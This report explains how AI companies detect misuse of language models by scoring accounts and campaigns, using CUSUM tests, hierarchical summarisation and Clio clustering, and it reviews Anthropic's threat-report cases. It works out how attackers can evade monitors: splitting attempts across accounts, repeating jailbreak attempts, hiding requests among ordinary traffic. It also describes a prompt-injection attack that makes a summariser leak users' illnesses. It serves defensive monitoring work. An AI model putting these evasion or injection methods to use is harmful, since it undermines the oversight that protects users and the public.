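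If the effect is general, staged tests will underestimate how often a model misbehaves. They will also give a monitor an unrepresentative set of positives, mostly from cases where the model did not detect the test or misbehaved anyway. Random samples of real work are not staged, but they contain few positives when misbehaviour is rare.

### Harm that nobody is hiding

Many harmful exchanges involve no attempt at evasion. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) distinguishes an AI system's mistakes from unauthorised actions and from strategies that nobody approved. A mistake does not become more common because a monitor overlooks it, unless training rewards it. The same is true when a chatbot confirms a user's delusion or gives a bad answer to someone in distress. People who openly ask for something harmful and stop after a refusal don't search for the monitor's weak points.

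Reweighting, cross-validation and recall estimates are still justified for harmful exchanges from people who aren't trying to evade the monitor, as long as the company updates them when its users or its model change. The company should therefore report recall separately for evasive and other harm wherever it can tell them apart. For example, if 20 of 100 harmful exchanges came from people who had found a type the monitor usually misses, and it caught 2 of those and 72 (90%) of the other 80, overall recall would be 74%, but recall on the evasive exchanges would be only 10%.

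## Scoring accounts and campaigns instead of single exchanges

Attackers often make many requests, and a request that looks harmless alone can be one step in a long project. A company can therefore score whole accounts, or campaigns that span many accounts. This changes how rare the positives are, how much evidence the company has about each one, and whether it can treat the monitor's errors as independent.

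Suppose the million exchanges in the running example come from 50,000 accounts with 20 exchanges each. If 100 accounts each produce one harmful exchange, 0.2% of accounts are positive, which is 20 times the prevalence among exchanges. If five accounts each produce 20 harmful exchanges, only 0.01% of accounts are positive, but the monitor has 20 chances to flag each one.

### Twenty attempts from one account

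Suppose one of those five attackers makes 20 attempts against a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If the monitor's errors are independent, it has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of flagging all 20. The attacker therefore has an 88% chance of getting at least one request past it, which is serious if a single answer is enough to cause harm. But the monitor also flags about 18 of the attempts on average.

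A harmless account with 20 exchanges gets 0.2 flags on average and has a 0.1% chance of getting three or more. If reviewers examine every account with at least three flags, they will see all five attackers and about 50 harmless accounts. Precision is then 9%, compared with 0.9% for single flags.

Closing accounts also limits how many times an attacker can try. If the company closes an account at its third flag, the attacker has a 27% chance of getting at least one of the first three attempts past the classifier. Opening seven accounts brings that chance back up to 89%, so this defence depends on how hard it is to open new ones.

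### When errors cluster

Some users trigger more false alarms than others. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, found groups of harmless conversations that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged, including programming questions related to security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Someone who asks one such question will probably ask more, and a novelist who writes about violent crime will probably keep sending requests about it.

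Suppose 1% of harmless accounts have a 20% false-positive rate and the rest have 0.8%, so the average is still 1%. The table shows how many harmless accounts would be sent to reviewers at each threshold. All five attackers reach every threshold.

| Flags needed for a review | Harmless accounts, independent errors | Harmless accounts, clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,100 | 7,900 |
| 2 | 840 | 1,000 |
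| 3 | 50 | 420 |
| 4 | 2 | 300 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |

With clustering, a three-flag rule has a precision of only 1.2%, and nearly all the harmless accounts it selects belong to the 1% of users with unusual interests. A ten-flag rule solves this problem but is easier to evade. If an attacker splits the 20 attempts evenly between two accounts, each account has only a 35% chance of reaching ten flags, and if the attacker uses three accounts with about seven attempts each, none can reach ten. Under the three-flag rule, an account with four attempts still has a 95% chance of being caught, and the attacker would need ten accounts with two attempts each to be certain of evading it.

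Misses also cluster, because recall varies with the type of attack. If one attacker in ten used a type that the monitor never caught, and the monitor always caught the other types, only 10% of attackers would get anything through in 20 attempts, but those attackers would never be flagged.

### How risk grows with attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation for repeated attempts to jailbreak a model. Each harmful request has its own chance of success per attempt, and these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests that still fail after N attempts is then approximately

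Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β) × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share falls as a power of N, much more slowly than if every request had the same chance. The table applies the model to evading a monitor, with an average miss rate of 10% and the illustrative values α = 0.4 and β = 3.6.

| Attempts | At least one success, same 10% chance for all | At least one success, varying chances |
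|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 54% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 75% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 90% |

The simple calculation therefore overstates the risk from a moderate number of attempts. But variation also means a test with few attempts can make difficult requests look impossible. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests to predict success after 1,000. Their method was off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which assumed each request would keep its observed success rate, was off by 12.0 points, partly because it predicted that any request that had failed all 100 times would always fail.

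The best attack can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, adding text written by a specially trained model worked better on the first attempt than randomly altering letters and capitals. By the fifteenth attempt the random changes worked better, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the added text.

These percentages come from two older, small models and depend on an automated judge, whose false alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If the judge mislabeled 1 in 1,000 failed attempts as successes, 63% of requests that never succeeded would appear to succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

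### Adding up the evidence

Counting flags ignores how many exchanges an account has had. A better method adds a score for each exchange, its log-likelihood ratio:

ln(chance of this result in an abusive account ÷ chance in a harmless account)

Suppose a fifth of an abusive account's exchanges are harmful. The monitor flags 18.8% of its exchanges, compared with 1% for a harmless account. Each flag adds ln(18.8 ÷ 1), or 2.93, to the log-odds that an account is abusive, and each unflagged exchange adds ln(81.2 ÷ 99), or −0.20. If 1 in 10,000 accounts is abusive, an account with three flags in 20 exchanges has a 2% chance of being abusive. Four flags raise this to 34%, and five to 92%. An engineer who has calibrated scores can use them instead of yes-or-no flags to keep more information.

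A plain total works badly when an account changes hands. After 1,000 ordinary exchanges the total is about −167, so someone who stole the account could collect more than 50 flags before it turned positive. CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection, prevents this by never letting the total fall below zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + latest score)

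The monitor raises an alarm when an account's total passes a limit. With a limit of 10, four flags within twelve exchanges are enough to trigger it, whatever the account did before.

Unflagged exchanges lower the test's total, so it tends to rise only if more than about 6% of the account's exchanges are flagged. An attacker who hides one harmful request among 50 ordinary ones will therefore usually stay below the limit. The test also raises false alarms. A security researcher whose harmless exchanges are flagged 20% of the time will trigger one after about 23 exchanges, slightly sooner than the attacker in the example, who takes about 26. The company could compare researchers with other researchers, but attackers would then benefit from posing as researchers. A person or an automated system has to read what they wrote to tell the two apart.

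### Summarising before judging

Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how Anthropic did this after it let Claude operate computers in October 2024. Asking Claude to click a button could be part of testing a website or of running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and no classifier that reads one exchange can distinguish the two.

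A language model first summarizes each exchange, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent and any real-world effects. Hundreds of these summaries, usually all from the same user, then fit into one prompt, and the model writes a report on the overall pattern. It assigns a level of harm and cites representative exchanges so that a reviewer can check its conclusions. Its instructions cover a list of known harms and anything else that is clearly harmful. In use, it flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors, which were not on the list.

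Staff judged 96% of the exchange summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough, but Sumers and colleagues do not report recall for abusive accounts. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), monitors averaged 72% accuracy, and hierarchical summarisation added at most 4%. That paper tested harmful tasks by computer-using agents, so it is not direct evidence about click farms, where the harm appears only across many exchanges.

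### Clustering traffic to find unknown patterns

Summarising one account at a time cannot reveal a campaign spread over hundreds. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for patterns across accounts in four steps:

1. A language model extracts facts about each conversation, such as the task the user asked for.
2. Another model turns the description of the task into an embedding.
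3. An algorithm called k-means groups conversations whose embeddings are close together.
4. A language model names and summarises each group, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* contrasts this "bottom-up" search with the usual "top-down" rules and classifiers, which look for harms already defined. In one case, Clio revealed a large group of conversations in which many accounts requested search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were coordinated, and Anthropic removed them.

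Clustering also helps find a classifier's weaknesses. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that Anthropic's classifiers flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Auditors can use this comparison to find clusters where the classifiers probably miss harmful conversations, although the model's ratings are not true labels.

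Clio's developers estimate that it costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. On nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations, it recovered the correct broad category 94% of the time. It needs many similar conversations to form a group, so Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. They also do not automatically punish accounts for belonging to a suspicious group, since some members may be innocent.

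### What Anthropic's investigations found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, describes many cases in which the harm was not apparent from single exchanges. A group in northern Yemen split its work on missile guidance software across many sessions to hide its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play service. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer divided the work into small tasks.

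Anthropic found one of the nine influence operations in the report through a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group and another through a tip from OpenAI. It attributes the other seven to internal investigations or detections but doesn't explain which signals came first.

One flag can expose a campaign. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. It also blocked all the related exchanges, so monitoring had worked at the exchange level. But the application named a military research institute, and Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models and used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

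Several cases also confirm that an account is an imperfect unit to score. A hacker who attacked European political parties spent a month using stolen access keys and rotated them so that the attacks blended in with the owners' traffic. Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of copying Claude's abilities by training on its answers, used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. At the peak, these accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account, so each one still left plenty of evidence. Anthropic uses account metadata to link such accounts to one organisation before it acts, so that it can assess their evidence together.

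These are the operations that Anthropic found and considered most notable, so they can't be used to estimate what share of operations it misses. A broader search gives some idea of the false alarms. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Privacy, stored data and delay

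Account-level detection requires a company to keep conversations that it could otherwise delete. Anthropic had agreed with many business customers to discard their exchanges immediately after analysing them. In June 2026, it began requiring 30 days of storage for its most capable models, and customers in regulated industries objected.

Anthropic's response is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the data can stay in the customer's cloud storage under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials and send any flags to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. The Stack reports that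 OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month before Anthropic's announcement.

This answers much of the privacy objection, but the customer must now staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. That suits a bank whose key has been stolen, because the bank wants to stop the thief. It would not work if the customer were itself the problem, like the platform in the chikungunya case, which used a service without data storage to hide its content. An attacker who rotates keys stolen from several customers might also leave too little evidence with any one customer to be detected. Anthropic's announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

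Clustering raises a different privacy problem, because the summaries can leak private details from the conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested this by attacking a local copy of Clio that contained synthetic medical conversations. Clio discards small groups to protect privacy, so the attacker submits just enough fake conversations to form a large enough group with the target's. Hidden instructions in the fake conversations then make the summariser reveal the target's illness. An attacker who knew only the target's age, gender and one symptom could extract the illness in up to 65% of cases, and the extracted illnesses were almost always correct.

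Anthropic acknowledged the risk but questioned whether the attack was feasible in practice. When it opened Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to outside researchers in August 2026, it reported that hired testers had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider outsiders who plant conversations and then read the published summaries. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and keeps the link to each account, so privacy depends on restricting who can see the results. The attack also matters in safety work because, if planted text can make a summariser reveal a secret, it might also make one describe an abusive account as harmless.

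The remaining objection is that scoring accounts takes too long. In one intrusion in the threat report, criminals went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a weekly review would have come too late. A sequential test can be much faster because it updates after every exchange. An AI agent carrying out an intrusion may within minutes produce the 26 exchanges needed for an alarm, if enough of them raise flags. When a single answer could do the damage, no account-level test is fast enough, and the AI company still has to block that exchange.
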